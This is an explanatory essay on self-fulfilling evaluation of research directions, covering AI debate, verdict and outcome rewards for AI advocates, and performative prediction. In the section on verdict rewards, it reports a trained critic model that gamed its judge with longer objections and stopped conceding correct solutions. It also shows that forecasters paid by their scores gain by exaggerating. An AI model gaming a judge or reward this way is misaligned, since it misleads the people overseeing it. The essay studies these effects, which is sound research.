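# Self-fulfilling evaluation of research directions, and whether to reward AI advocates by results

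## How a research direction gets chosen, supported and judged

A research direction is a line of work, such as a method, a hypothesis or an agenda, that an organisation can fund and staff as a unit. Laboratories and funding agencies usually have more candidate directions than they can fund, so people argue for them and somebody decides. The chosen direction then receives researchers, equipment and attention, which help it succeed. Observers who later cite that success as proof of a sound decision are relying on a self-fulfilling evaluation, which is roughly one that helped to cause the evidence for itself. This problem arises with human advocates, and also with AI advocates whose developers reward them according to how the research turned out.

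*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tests how language models choose between research directions. In one sample question, a laboratory has trained AI search agents to answer questions from biomedical papers and has two options for what to do next. It could give the agents tools that working scientists use, such as a way to follow citations and a measure of how reliable a source is, or it could add points at which human experts approve, revise or redirect the agents' work.

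Suppose the laboratory has eight researchers and enough computing power for only one of the two directions. It assigns one AI system to argue for the tools and another to argue for expert review. After hearing both, the head of the laboratory chooses the tools and gives them all eight researchers and the whole computing budget. Three years later, the tools direction has a working system, a dataset that other groups use and a dozen papers, while expert review has a prototype that a visiting student built in one summer. Visitors conclude that the head chose well and that the AI system arguing for the tools had understood the field better than its opponent.

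Each of the two AI systems here is an advocate, a system assigned to argue for one direction. The head is the judge, the person or system that hears the arguments and allocates the resources. The laboratory could instead have consulted an adviser, an AI system free to recommend either direction or to forecast how well each would do.

The process has five steps. The advocates argue from the evidence available at the time, mostly pilot results, analogies with earlier work and cost estimates. The judge then endorses one direction, which means making the decision or public judgment that brings it resources. The resources arrive and attract more, as students want to join the busy group and outsiders build on its dataset. The work then produces results. Finally, people judge the original argument by those results.

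The visitors treat the results as an independent test of what the winning advocate said, but the results exist partly because that advocate won. If the head had picked expert review, the same eight people would have spent three years on it, and the visitors might now be admiring a different system and praising the other advocate. Nobody can observe this counterfactual outcome, which would have followed from the choice the head did not make. Nobody can directly observe the resource effect either, which is the difference between how a direction does with support and how it would do without it.

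The results carry some information, because some directions fail however much support they get. Three well-funded years with nothing to show would have been evidence against the chosen direction. But if both proposals were decent, the visitors would probably have found the well-supported direction thriving and the poorly supported one struggling, whichever had won. If the head trusts the winning advocate more next time, a mistake in the first round carries over into the second.

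### AI debate

The hearing in the laboratory is a form of AI debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In its basic form, two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system can gain only at the other's expense, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

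Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems asked where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had not thought about passports now has one narrow factual point to settle. The method depends on their claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, telling the truth is the best way to win. In a first experiment, they used a simple program as the judge and had it identify handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them and the liar had to commit to a false answer beforehand.

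Debaters in this game choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. The laboratory's advocates cannot choose what they defend. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) analyses a setting closer to theirs, in which two agents argue for two courses of action before a less-informed decision-maker, and each agent cares only about being chosen. The agents can use only arguments that the facts permit. Ideally, the side that deserves to win has more such arguments, and Heckett and Conitzer prove that when it has many more, the decision-maker can set rules that rarely pick the wrong side. In their running example, a politician asks two economists for historical cases in which a higher minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. These cases are in the past, and the politician can check every one they submit.

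### Why nobody can check the answer on the day

The laboratory's head has no such record to consult. Irving and colleagues noted that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Choosing between research directions is harder, because the coin has already landed, while nobody has yet tried either of the laboratory's directions at scale. The judge's decision determines which one anybody will try.

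*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the same year as the proposal, already asked whether debate's central assumption holds outside statements that are easy to fact-check. Trehan and Chopra faced this difficulty when they built their test. Researchers have to choose a direction before they have a reliable measure of success, so the test could not have an answer key. Instead, they took 80 pairs of directions from 19 machine-learning papers. One direction in each pair was the next step that the paper's own authors recommended, and the other was a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Eight language models saw each pair in both orders and chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs. In a small pilot with ten people, 58 of 95 choices matched the authors' recommendation. These figures measure only agreement with the authors,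 who may have been wrong about their own next step.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes carrying out research from deciding what to research. Execution can be checked because code runs or fails and a benchmark returns a score, and automation has advanced quickly there. The survey treats setting direction as the standard example of a task without such a check, and as the part of research that humans still do. It also reports a problem with using language models to judge research proposals. Twelve leading models showed a pervasive bias towards optimism on a benchmark of 1,099 proposals, which were reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' ratings of their soundness.

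Human judges are vulnerable too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss plans to have AI systems do the research that makes later AI systems safe. They count allocating resources between research directions among the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment goes wrong systematically. As evidence, they cite the nineteenth-century physicists who accepted a light-carrying aether with little to support it. They also expect human researchers to become more like a funding body as automation proceeds, evaluating what AI systems produce and deciding where resources go, which would put more people in the position of the laboratory's head.

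Bowkis and colleagues think it unclear whether debate would help them, partly because breaking a fuzzy question into smaller ones can leave small questions that are still fuzzy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact condition. Under its protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy, provided the disputed claim breaks down into sub-claims in a stable way. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and a debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers the debater relies on must fail to support it, so an opponent who checks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. If the debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error overturns it, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets the opponent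 win by showing that the argument is this fragile.

Even a stable argument has to end in a sub-claim that a human can judge directly. An argument for "Most published papers support this assumption" can end in a claim that someone can check by reading a paper. But an argument for "Eight researchers can make citation tools work within three years" ends in guesses about work that nobody has done, and how that work goes will depend on who gets the eight researchers.

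### What the 2026 experiments support

The evidence for debate has grown for questions whose answers somebody can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate improves reward labels, the judgments of right or wrong that developers can use as rewards in training. A stronger model proposed solutions to programming and logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged them. The judge heard the proposer defend its answer, either alone or against a critic. Adding the critic improved the labels in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

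In all three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better at this than the unaided judge, and the judges checked less when they had a critic. One of these judges worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues would like to use debate for research ideation and long-range planning, but they call its transfer to these fuzzier domains a hypothesis that their experiments do not test.

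In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reading a debate also made human judges more accurate, raising their accuracy on little-known scientific and technological developments from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for AI judges were mixed, with a clear gain for one model and an apparent loss for another. The researchers again knew the right answers beforehand. Both studies are encouraging for debate over facts, but they provide little evidence about the choice between citation tools and expert review.

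### Verdict reward and outcome reward

A verdict reward trains an advocate by rewarding it immediately for winning the judge's decision. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way at Google DeepMind. The model both solved mathematics problems and criticized the solutions, and a weaker model voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Debate made it harder for the model to exploit the judge's mistakes than training a solver alone did, and the solver stayed accurate for longer.

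The same experiments show how a verdict reward can go wrong without safeguards. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. In a later version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It conceded often at first but rarely by the end, since it got no reward for conceding. The researchers could detect these problems because mathematics problems come with an answer key, and Kenton and colleagues leave open whether debate's benefits extend to fields without one. In the laboratory, a verdict reward would reward the tools advocate equally for persuading the head whether or not the tools were a dead end.

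An outcome reward is therefore appealing. The advocate receives it later, according to how the research turned out, so an advocate that talks the laboratory into a dead end receives little. Eloquence may sway the laboratory's head, but it can't make a broken search tool find the right paper. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) make a practical version of this case in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*. They note that judges can assess an idea's novelty or clarity immediately, but that its uptake by other researchers takes years to show. Kale and colleagues therefore used published computer-science papers to train a model to predict how many citations a year an idea would attract, and rewarded an idea generator according to the predictions. The generator's score on their measure of estimated impact rose from about 31% to 52%.

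Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, had already done something similar, treating citations as a scientific community's judgment of a paper. They trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to pick the one with more citations. Its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, and they then used it to reward a second model for proposing ideas. Both teams used a learned forecast instead of waiting years to see how the new ideas turned out. Still, the forecast was based on what had happened to real papers, unlike the opinion of a judge who has only been persuaded.

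Some objections to rewarding outcomes concern how outcomes are measured. Trehan and Chopra cite earlier research according to which citation counts and journal decisions reflect visibility, prestige and connections more than the quality of the work. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-Centric Research* that a project's final result depends on many choices and on how well they were carried out, so the result alone does not show which choices were appropriate. A good direction can fail because of poor execution. Both teams also train on published papers, so their data leave out directions that produced no papers because nobody staffed them.

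Better measures would solve part of this, but the laboratory's problem would remain even if the head could measure the achievements of the tools direction perfectly. Those achievements are real, and the tools advocate would be rewarded for them, but the direction got the eight researchers who produced them because its advocate won the argument. Rewarding advocates by outcomes seems to give them a reason to be accurate, but it is unclear whether it still does when winning the argument helps to produce the outcome.

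## What makes an evaluation self-fulfilling

The visitors who praised the winning advocate made a kind of mistake that sociologists have studied since the 1940s. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a healthy bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the belief come true. He thought such prophecies perpetuate "a reign of error", because the people who spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof that they were right from the beginning.

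King and Mertens, who write on the philosophy of automated prediction, break the process into four elements. Someone must treat the prediction as credible, and someone must use it, either by acting on it or planning around it. The thing predicted must be sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome must result from it. All four are present in the laboratory, where the tools project depended on the staff that the head's decision gave it.

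King and Mertens worry most that a self-fulfilling prediction can be wrong without anyone noticing. They imagine two police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, without knowing that a software fault has made the forecasts random. Both captains check the forecasts against the crime figures. One sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime, so the forecasts look accurate. The other rotates which officers patrol those places without changing how many, and finds after a month that the forecasts are useless.

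### Does the evaluation have to start out false?

Merton's bank was solvent before the rumour, so the rumour was false. The laboratory's case is less clear, since citation tools may have been the right choice all along. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, notes that sometimes there is no earlier fact that could make a belief false. If the police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceable. Biggs therefore allows the belief to be either false or arbitrary, where a belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality.

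Biggs's test is whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. Suppose a teacher thinks a student is brilliant and gives her harder material and more encouragement, and the student excels. The belief was self-fulfilling if she would have done poorly with a teacher who thought her mediocre, but if she would have excelled anyway, it only reflected her ability. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief simply followed the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but this is not a self-fulfilling prophecy in his sense, since they know why they do it.

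An evaluation can also help bring about an outcome without guaranteeing it. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) describes an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters plan to flip coins. Jones can win only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of about one in a thousand. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Jones is now almost certain to win. Kopec counts a prediction as self-fulfilling, at least weakly, if announcing it makes it more likely to come true.

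In *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, Lowe (2018) does not require a self-fulfilling prediction to come true. One economic hypothesis predicts that people will contribute nothing to a public good if they can benefit from it without paying. Lowe supposes that people who have heard this prediction contribute 20% of their money, while those who have not contribute 50%. The prediction is false of both groups, but Lowe regards this as a strong case of self-fulfilment because hearing the prediction brought people's behaviour much closer to what it predicted.

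His figures come from real experiments from 1981, in which economics graduate students contributed about 20% and other groups usually averaged between 40% and 60%. Researchers still disagree about whether studying economics makes people more selfish or selfish people choose to study it. The laboratory's visitors should have similarly disagreed about whether the tools direction became strong because its advocate won the argument, or the advocate won because the direction was already strong.

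An evaluation of a research direction is self-fulfilling to the extent that it helps cause the result that people later cite as evidence for it. The evaluation may have been true, false or arbitrary when it was made. A head who knows how much the eight researchers contributed, and discounts the results accordingly, can cite them without being misled, but people who cite them at full value are misled.

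### Good forecasts and good investments

This definition should not cover every forecast that somebody acts on. If a geologist says that there is oil under a field and a company drills and finds it, the drilling revealed oil that was already there. Some research is like this, and an advocate who recommends it deserves credit when it succeeds.

It helps to separate three things that the tools advocate might have told the head:

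- The tools direction will succeed.
- The tools direction will succeed if it gets eight researchers.
- With eight researchers, the tools direction will achieve more than expert review would.

The head's endorsement helps make the plain forecast of success true. It lets the laboratory test the conditional forecast without making it true, much as drilling tests the geologist's claim. If the tools were workable beforehand and the advocate promised only that eight researchers could build them, their success reflects a correct forecast and a sound investment. But the head had to choose between two directions, so the comparison between them also needed to be right. It remains untested because nobody assigned eight researchers to expert review.

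Predictions can also defeat themselves, and Merton called these "suicidal" prophecies. Suppose an adviser warns the head that the tools will fail because the citation database is full of errors. The head pays someone to clean the database, and the tools work. The prediction was wrong partly because the warning was useful. Somebody will probably notice that the forecast was wrong and ask why. When an evaluation fulfills itself, the forecast matches the result, so nobody has an obvious reason to look further.

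### Three ways an endorsement can confirm itself

The simplest way for an evaluation to fulfill itself is through real results. The eight researchers write and debug software, and after three years the tools do what the advocate said they would. An outside group that tested the tools without knowing who built them would also find that they work.

An endorsement can also raise the measure of success without adding anything of value. King and Mertens give the example of a teacher who expects a student to do well and therefore marks an adequate essay generously, although the student has learned no more than she otherwise would have. In research, a reviewer may read a paper more charitably because it comes from a much-discussed group. Citation counts, which partly reflect visibility and prestige, can rise in the same way. Biggs would not count the generous marking as self-fulfilling, since the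 student has not really improved. It belongs here because people use marks, reviews and citations as evidence, whatever produced them.

Finally, the endorsement may prevent anyone from properly testing the rejected direction. King and Mertens describe doctors who predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support because of that prediction. The patient dies, and the doctors can never learn from this case whether they were wrong. In Merton's main example, white trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers from their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, and many of the excluded workers then had little choice but to take strikebreaking jobs. Strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in the industries whose unions later admitted them.

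In the laboratory, the visiting student's prototype now looks like a fair sample of what expert review can do. The lack of a proper trial can protect a poor choice as well as a good one. Even if the tools had disappointed everyone, the head could have said that nobody had shown anything better.

### Neural networks and the chips that suited them

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her best-known example is the neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to do the enormous number of multiplications needed to train a large network. For many years, most of the field considered the approach a dead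 end.

Graphics processors, originally developed for video games, can do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics processors, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Opinion in the field changed quickly after that.

The long period of neglect fits the definition quite well. A low opinion of neural networks discouraged people from working on them or building hardware for them, and the poor results that followed seemed to confirm that opinion. The breakthrough fits less well, because it relied on chips whose development had been paid for by people who played video games. Neural networks got suitable hardware by luck, not because anyone had earlier judged them promising.

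What happened next is closer to a self-fulfilling evaluation. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Google DeepMind researchers Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a loop in which chips suit certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies build even more specialised chips for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Because transformers train efficiently on existing chips, they attract better tools and more investment, and their dominance can start to look like a theoretical necessity. The paper adds that this does not show that other designs were superior.

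Critics think Hooker's account gives chance too large a role. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), a blog post whose author admits to overstating the case for effect, argues that brains and neural networks implement the same basic principles of intelligence, and that hardware determines how engineers apply those principles but does not make the choice of winners arbitrary. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also present an argument they trace to the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who holds that the winning methods are those that keep improving with more computing power. On that view, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, won fairly.

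The critics have a good case that neural networks were better than the methods most researchers preferred in the 1990s. They have less evidence about methods that would need different chips, because hardly anyone has been able to try those at scale. Even the blog post says that researchers have explored brain-like hardware far less than mainstream hardware. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model what would have happened under other conditions.

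### The amyloid hypothesis

In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that Alzheimer's disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. Their proposal was supported by the fact that some families with a mutation in the gene for amyloid's parent protein develop the disease unusually early. Over the next three decades amyloid became the leading target for drug development.

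People disagree about whether the amyloid hypothesis crowded out better ideas. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the medical publication *STAT* that researchers with other theories blamed amyloid's supporters for their difficulty getting grants and publishing papers. Defenders reply that the genetic evidence justified the hypothesis's priority. Both positions could be true. The complaints are evidence that rival theories lost support, but not that any of them would have produced a treatment.

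The treatments that did emerge from the amyloid programme have small effects. In a large trial of the antibody lecanemab, reported in 2022, patients on the drug declined by 0.45 points less over 18 months than patients on a placebo, on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning. In a 2026 review of 17 trials of anti-amyloid antibodies with 20,342 participants, the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane judged the effects on cognition and dementia severity "trivial" at 18 months, according to *Cochrane Review*, an article in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

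The World Alzheimer Report of the same year is more favourable. According to *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why* (Cassella, 2026), the report cites drugs that modestly slow early decline as one reason to stop calling the disease untreatable. An average over 17 trials can hide differences between drugs, and people also disagree about how much slowing is worthwhile.

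On either reading, thirty years of support did not turn amyloid removal into a cure, so the evidence could go against the idea, and it did. The hypothesis still affected how drugs based on it were judged. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the antibody aducanumab because it cleared amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Clearing amyloid is a good sign if amyloid drives the disease, but whether it does was the question at issue. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to meaningfully benefit patients with early disease.

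Meanwhile, tau, the other main protein associated with Alzheimer's, has begun to look promising as a target. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports interim results for diranersen, a drug aimed at tau. After 96 weeks, patients on one dose had declined 38% less than patients who began the trial on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale. This was a mid-stage trial, and the figure comes from the dose that performed best, so a larger trial may well find a smaller effect.

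The result shows that people could have inferred little from the earlier absence of a successful tau drug. Even if the result holds up, it will not prove that funders should have backed tau in the 1990s, because several antibodies against tau have failed in trials and diranersen relies on a gene-silencing technique that matured later.

### Sparse autoencoders

The third history comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates the activity inside a language model into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept people can recognise, such as a place or a grammatical error. The method became very popular in 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind's interpretability team invested heavily in it and in 2024 released Gemma Scope, a public collection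 of more than 400 sparse autoencoders.

In March 2025 the same team published disappointing results from a test of whether the features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that works directly on the model's internal activity, did better than classifiers built on the autoencoders' features. The team announced that it would give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

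If the team had counted papers and released tools, the direction would have looked like a success, in large part because the team had invested in it. The team found the problem by comparing the method with a rival on the same task, which was easy because a linear probe takes almost no work to build. The laboratory's head can't test expert review as easily, because a fair trial would take another eight researchers and three years.

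Work on sparse autoencoders continued. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which provides sparse autoencoders and related tools for a newer family of models. Other groups still use similar techniques to trace how language models arrive at their answers. A negative evaluation can also fulfil itself. If every group had instead abandoned sparse autoencoders after one set of poor results, nobody would have improved them, and the lack of progress would have seemed to confirm the decision.

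### Can nature refuse?

Merton thought that self-fulfilling prophecies occur only in human affairs, and remarked that predictions about Halley's comet do not change its orbit. A scientist could similarly object that money cannot make a false theorem true or a useless drug work, so a direction that rests on a mistake will eventually fail however much support it gets. On this view, successful directions are more likely than failed ones to have been sound, so success is evidence that the advocate was right.

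The premise about theorems and drugs is correct, and the amyloid trials illustrate it. It applies less well to research directions that aim to build something. Before the researchers started work, there was no fact about how accurate the laboratory's citation tools were. Their accuracy depends partly on what is technically possible and partly on how many people worked on improving them and for how long.

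The next step, that mistaken directions eventually fail, assumes that somebody measures success properly. Biggs describes an operation for angina, chest pain caused by heart disease. The operation seemed impressively good at relieving pain until surgeons compared it with a sham version and found that it had no physical benefit. The patients' relief had come from their belief in the treatment, which enthusiastic surgeons had strengthened.

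Kopec shows how to calculate how much success favours sound directions. He divides the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The further this ratio rises above 1, the stronger the evidence for the hypothesis. A ratio of exactly 1 means the observation is no evidence either way.

In his example, three voters, A, B and C, each flip a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst believes A will vote for X and so predicts that X will win. If A votes for X, X wins unless both B and C choose Y, so X's chance of winning is 3/4. If A votes for Y, X needs both other votes, and the chance is 1/4. X is therefore three times as likely to win if the analyst is right about A.

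Now suppose the analyst announces the prediction and B decides to vote for X as a result. X is then certain to win if A also votes for X, and has a 1/2 chance otherwise. The ratio falls from 3 to 2, so the victory is still evidence for the analyst's belief, but weaker. If the announcement had guaranteed X's victory whatever A did, the ratio would have been 1.

Kopec also gives a case in which the announcement strengthens the evidence. The announcement makes X certain to win if the analyst is right about A, but leaves X's chance at 1/4 if the analyst is wrong, which raises the ratio to 4. Generous funding can have this effect on research. If even an excellent idea needs a large laboratory to achieve anything, and a bad idea would fail even with one, then a well-funded success is strong evidence that the idea was good. The objection is therefore correct that success usually remains evidence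 of something.

Its conclusion still does not follow, because the tools advocate had argued that the tools were a better choice than expert review. Suppose that either direction, with eight researchers, had a 90% chance of producing a working system, and that the question was which system would be more useful to scientists. The tools were then very likely to succeed whether or not they were the better choice. Their success rules out the possibility that they were hopeless, which would have made expert review the better choice, but it provides almost no other evidence about which direction was better.

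### When concentrating support is right

The head should not necessarily have divided the researchers equally, because some directions produce very little without a critical mass of support. If each of the laboratory's projects needs at least six people to build a usable system, two teams of four will produce two unfinished prototypes. The head would do better to staff one project fully, even when the arguments for the two are almost equally good.

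Computing hardware has the same property on a larger scale. Hooker reports that early special-purpose chips for neural networks lacked the critical mass of users needed to make them profitable. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a deadlock in which nobody uses an unfamiliar kind of hardware because it lacks support, and it lacks support because nobody uses it. But when everyone works on one platform, each improvement helps everyone else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) therefore calls the hardware lottery double-edged. Concentrating on methods that suit existing chips can speed up progress, but it can also hold back methods that might prove better in the long run, such as text diffusion models, which, unlike the usual language models, refine a whole passage at once.

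A head who concentrates support for this reason is much like the British drivers. It makes sense for them all to keep to the left, but nobody concludes from the smooth traffic that the left is the better side. The head could also say openly that the laboratory had to pick one direction, and that the tools seemed slightly more promising at the time. The visitors should also judge the expert-review prototype differently if that direction needed a critical mass. If it took six people to produce anything usable, one student's summer of work would have looked unimpressive however good the idea was.

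## A model of endorsement, resources and persistent error

A laboratory can keep funding the weaker of two research directions for years while interpreting all its results correctly. An example with made-up numbers shows how. In it, a judge can fund only one of two directions, A and B. Each direction has one fixed chance of producing a working system in a three-year round if it is funded, and another if it is not.

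| Direction | Chance of success with funding | Chance of success without funding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 |

B is more likely than A to succeed, with or without funding. It also gains more from funding, with a resource effect of 0.60 compared with 0.50 for A. If the judge funds B, the expected number of successes is 0.80 from B plus 0.10 from A, or 0.90 in total. If the judge funds A, it is 0.60 from A plus 0.20 from B, or 0.80 in total.

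Now suppose A's advocate wins the first argument. After many rounds, the judge's records show that A succeeded 60% of the time and B 20%. A judge who backs the direction with the better record will keep funding A. If B's advocate had won instead, the records would show 80% for B and 10% for A, and the judge would keep funding B. Either choice produces data that favors it, although the laboratory gets one fewer success every ten rounds if the judge chooses A.

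All the numbers in the records are correct, but the judge goes wrong by comparing A with support to B without it. The useful comparison is between the two with support, 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B, but a judge who always funds A never sees how B does with support.

### When the error persists

The judge stays with A as long as A's success rate with funding is higher than B's without it, and here 0.60 is well above 0.20. Equivalently, A's resource effect must be larger than B's head start, the amount by which B would beat A if neither had funding. B's head start is only 0.10, so A could be much worse than it is and still keep its funding.

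This condition does not depend on B's success rate with funding. If B were certain to succeed with funding, choosing it would yield 1.10 expected successes instead of 0.90. The records of a judge who funds A would still look the same, so a large mistake is no easier to notice than a small one.

The error ends if one of the two rates in the condition changes enough. A might turn out to be a dead end, so that its success rate falls below 0.20 even with funding. Or outsiders might take up B and raise its success rate above 0.60 without the judge's money. Something like this happened to neural networks, when video game players paid for the chips that neural networks needed.

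A judge who wants as many successes as possible should not switch to B at that point. Once B succeeds more than 60% of the time on other people's money, the judge's budget can add less than 0.40 to its chances, because no probability exceeds 1, while the same budget still adds 0.50 to A's chances. Success rates are a poor guide to allocation here, because the total number of successes depends on how much the money raises each direction's chances.

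### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers study this kind of problem as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The bank charges applicants it considers risky a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default.

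Machine learning usually assumes that the data would have been the same whichever model the bank used. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption and introduce a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that would follow from using model θ. In the laboratory, the judge's choice takes the place of the model, and the map has two entries. Choosing A leads to success rates of 0.60 for A and 0.20 for B, and choosing B leads to 0.10 for A and 0.80 for B.

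The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on a case Z. The model affects the average loss both by determining the predictions and by helping to determine the data.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model has produced. If a bank keeps retraining its model on the latest data, the model will stop changing once it is stable.

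For the judge, the loss is the failure rate of the direction it endorses. On the data produced by funding A, endorsing A has a loss of 0.40 and endorsing B appears to have a loss of 0.80, so A is stable. On the data produced by funding B, endorsing B has a loss of 0.20 and endorsing A appears to have a loss of 0.90, so B is also stable. But the performative risk is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B, so only B is optimal.

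An optimal choice need not be stable either. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a simplified version, the chance of heads is 1/2 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias, θ is how far above 1/2 the forecaster puts the chance of heads, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. With squared error as the loss, the stable forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

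Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. A forecaster who ignores the feedback says 70%, which raises the chance of heads to 74%. Saying 74% raises it to 74.8%, and repeated adjustments converge on the stable forecast of 75%, where the forecast matches the chance of heads. The optimal forecast, which minimizes the average squared error, is about 83%, although the chance of heads is then only about 77%. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, so paying forecasters by their scores would give them a reason to exaggerate.

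### When the only stable choice is the worst one

The two forecasts for the coin are fairly close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models always lie near each other if the loss and the distribution map meet certain conditions. However, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this guarantee can be too weak to be useful. They construct a problem whose only stable point has the highest performative risk of all the available choices.

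Their abstract construction can describe a laboratory deciding how much to commit to a direction that also needs outside help. The laboratory commits θ, between 0 and 1, and outsiders commit z. The laboratory gains θ times z and gives up half of θ squared. The outsiders always commit three quarters as much as the laboratory.

If the laboratory starts with full commitment, the outsiders commit 0.75 and the net benefit is 0.25. The laboratory then calculates from its data that, with outsiders at 0.75, its own best commitment is also 0.75, for a net benefit of 0.28. When it cuts back to that level, the outsiders cut their commitment to 0.56, and the net benefit falls to 0.14 instead of rising to 0.28. Further adjustments have the same effect, until both commitments approach zero. At zero, nobody sees a reason in the data to change anything, although every other level of commitment would have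 been better.

In this version, the decline happens whenever the outsiders commit less than the laboratory but more than half as much. Within that range, retraining converges to zero, the worst choice, from every starting point. The laboratory is worse off than the judge choosing between A and B, who would have stayed with B after starting there.

Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas approved and cannot tell whether outsiders would find them reasonable. They argue that a decision-maker must anticipate how others will respond, because adjusting afterwards leads only to a stable model.

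Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* why anticipating the response is hard. The data a model produced are enough to check whether it is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how each alternative would perform on the data that alternative would have produced. The judge's records can establish that A is stable, but they don't show how B does with funding.

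### Several forecasts can all be accurate

The laboratory might instead ask an adviser how likely A is to succeed, and give A that share of the money a fully funded project would get. If the adviser's forecast is p and success rises in proportion to funding, A's success rate is

f(p) = 0.10 + 0.50p.

If the forecast is 0.60, A gets 60% of the money and succeeds 40% of the time. If the adviser lowers the forecast to 0.40 to match, the success rate falls to 0.30. A forecast of 0.30 lowers it again, to 0.25. Each such revision halves the gap between the forecast and the success rate, and the forecast approaches 0.20, where f(p) = p. This is a fixed point, a forecast that is accurate once its own influence is counted.

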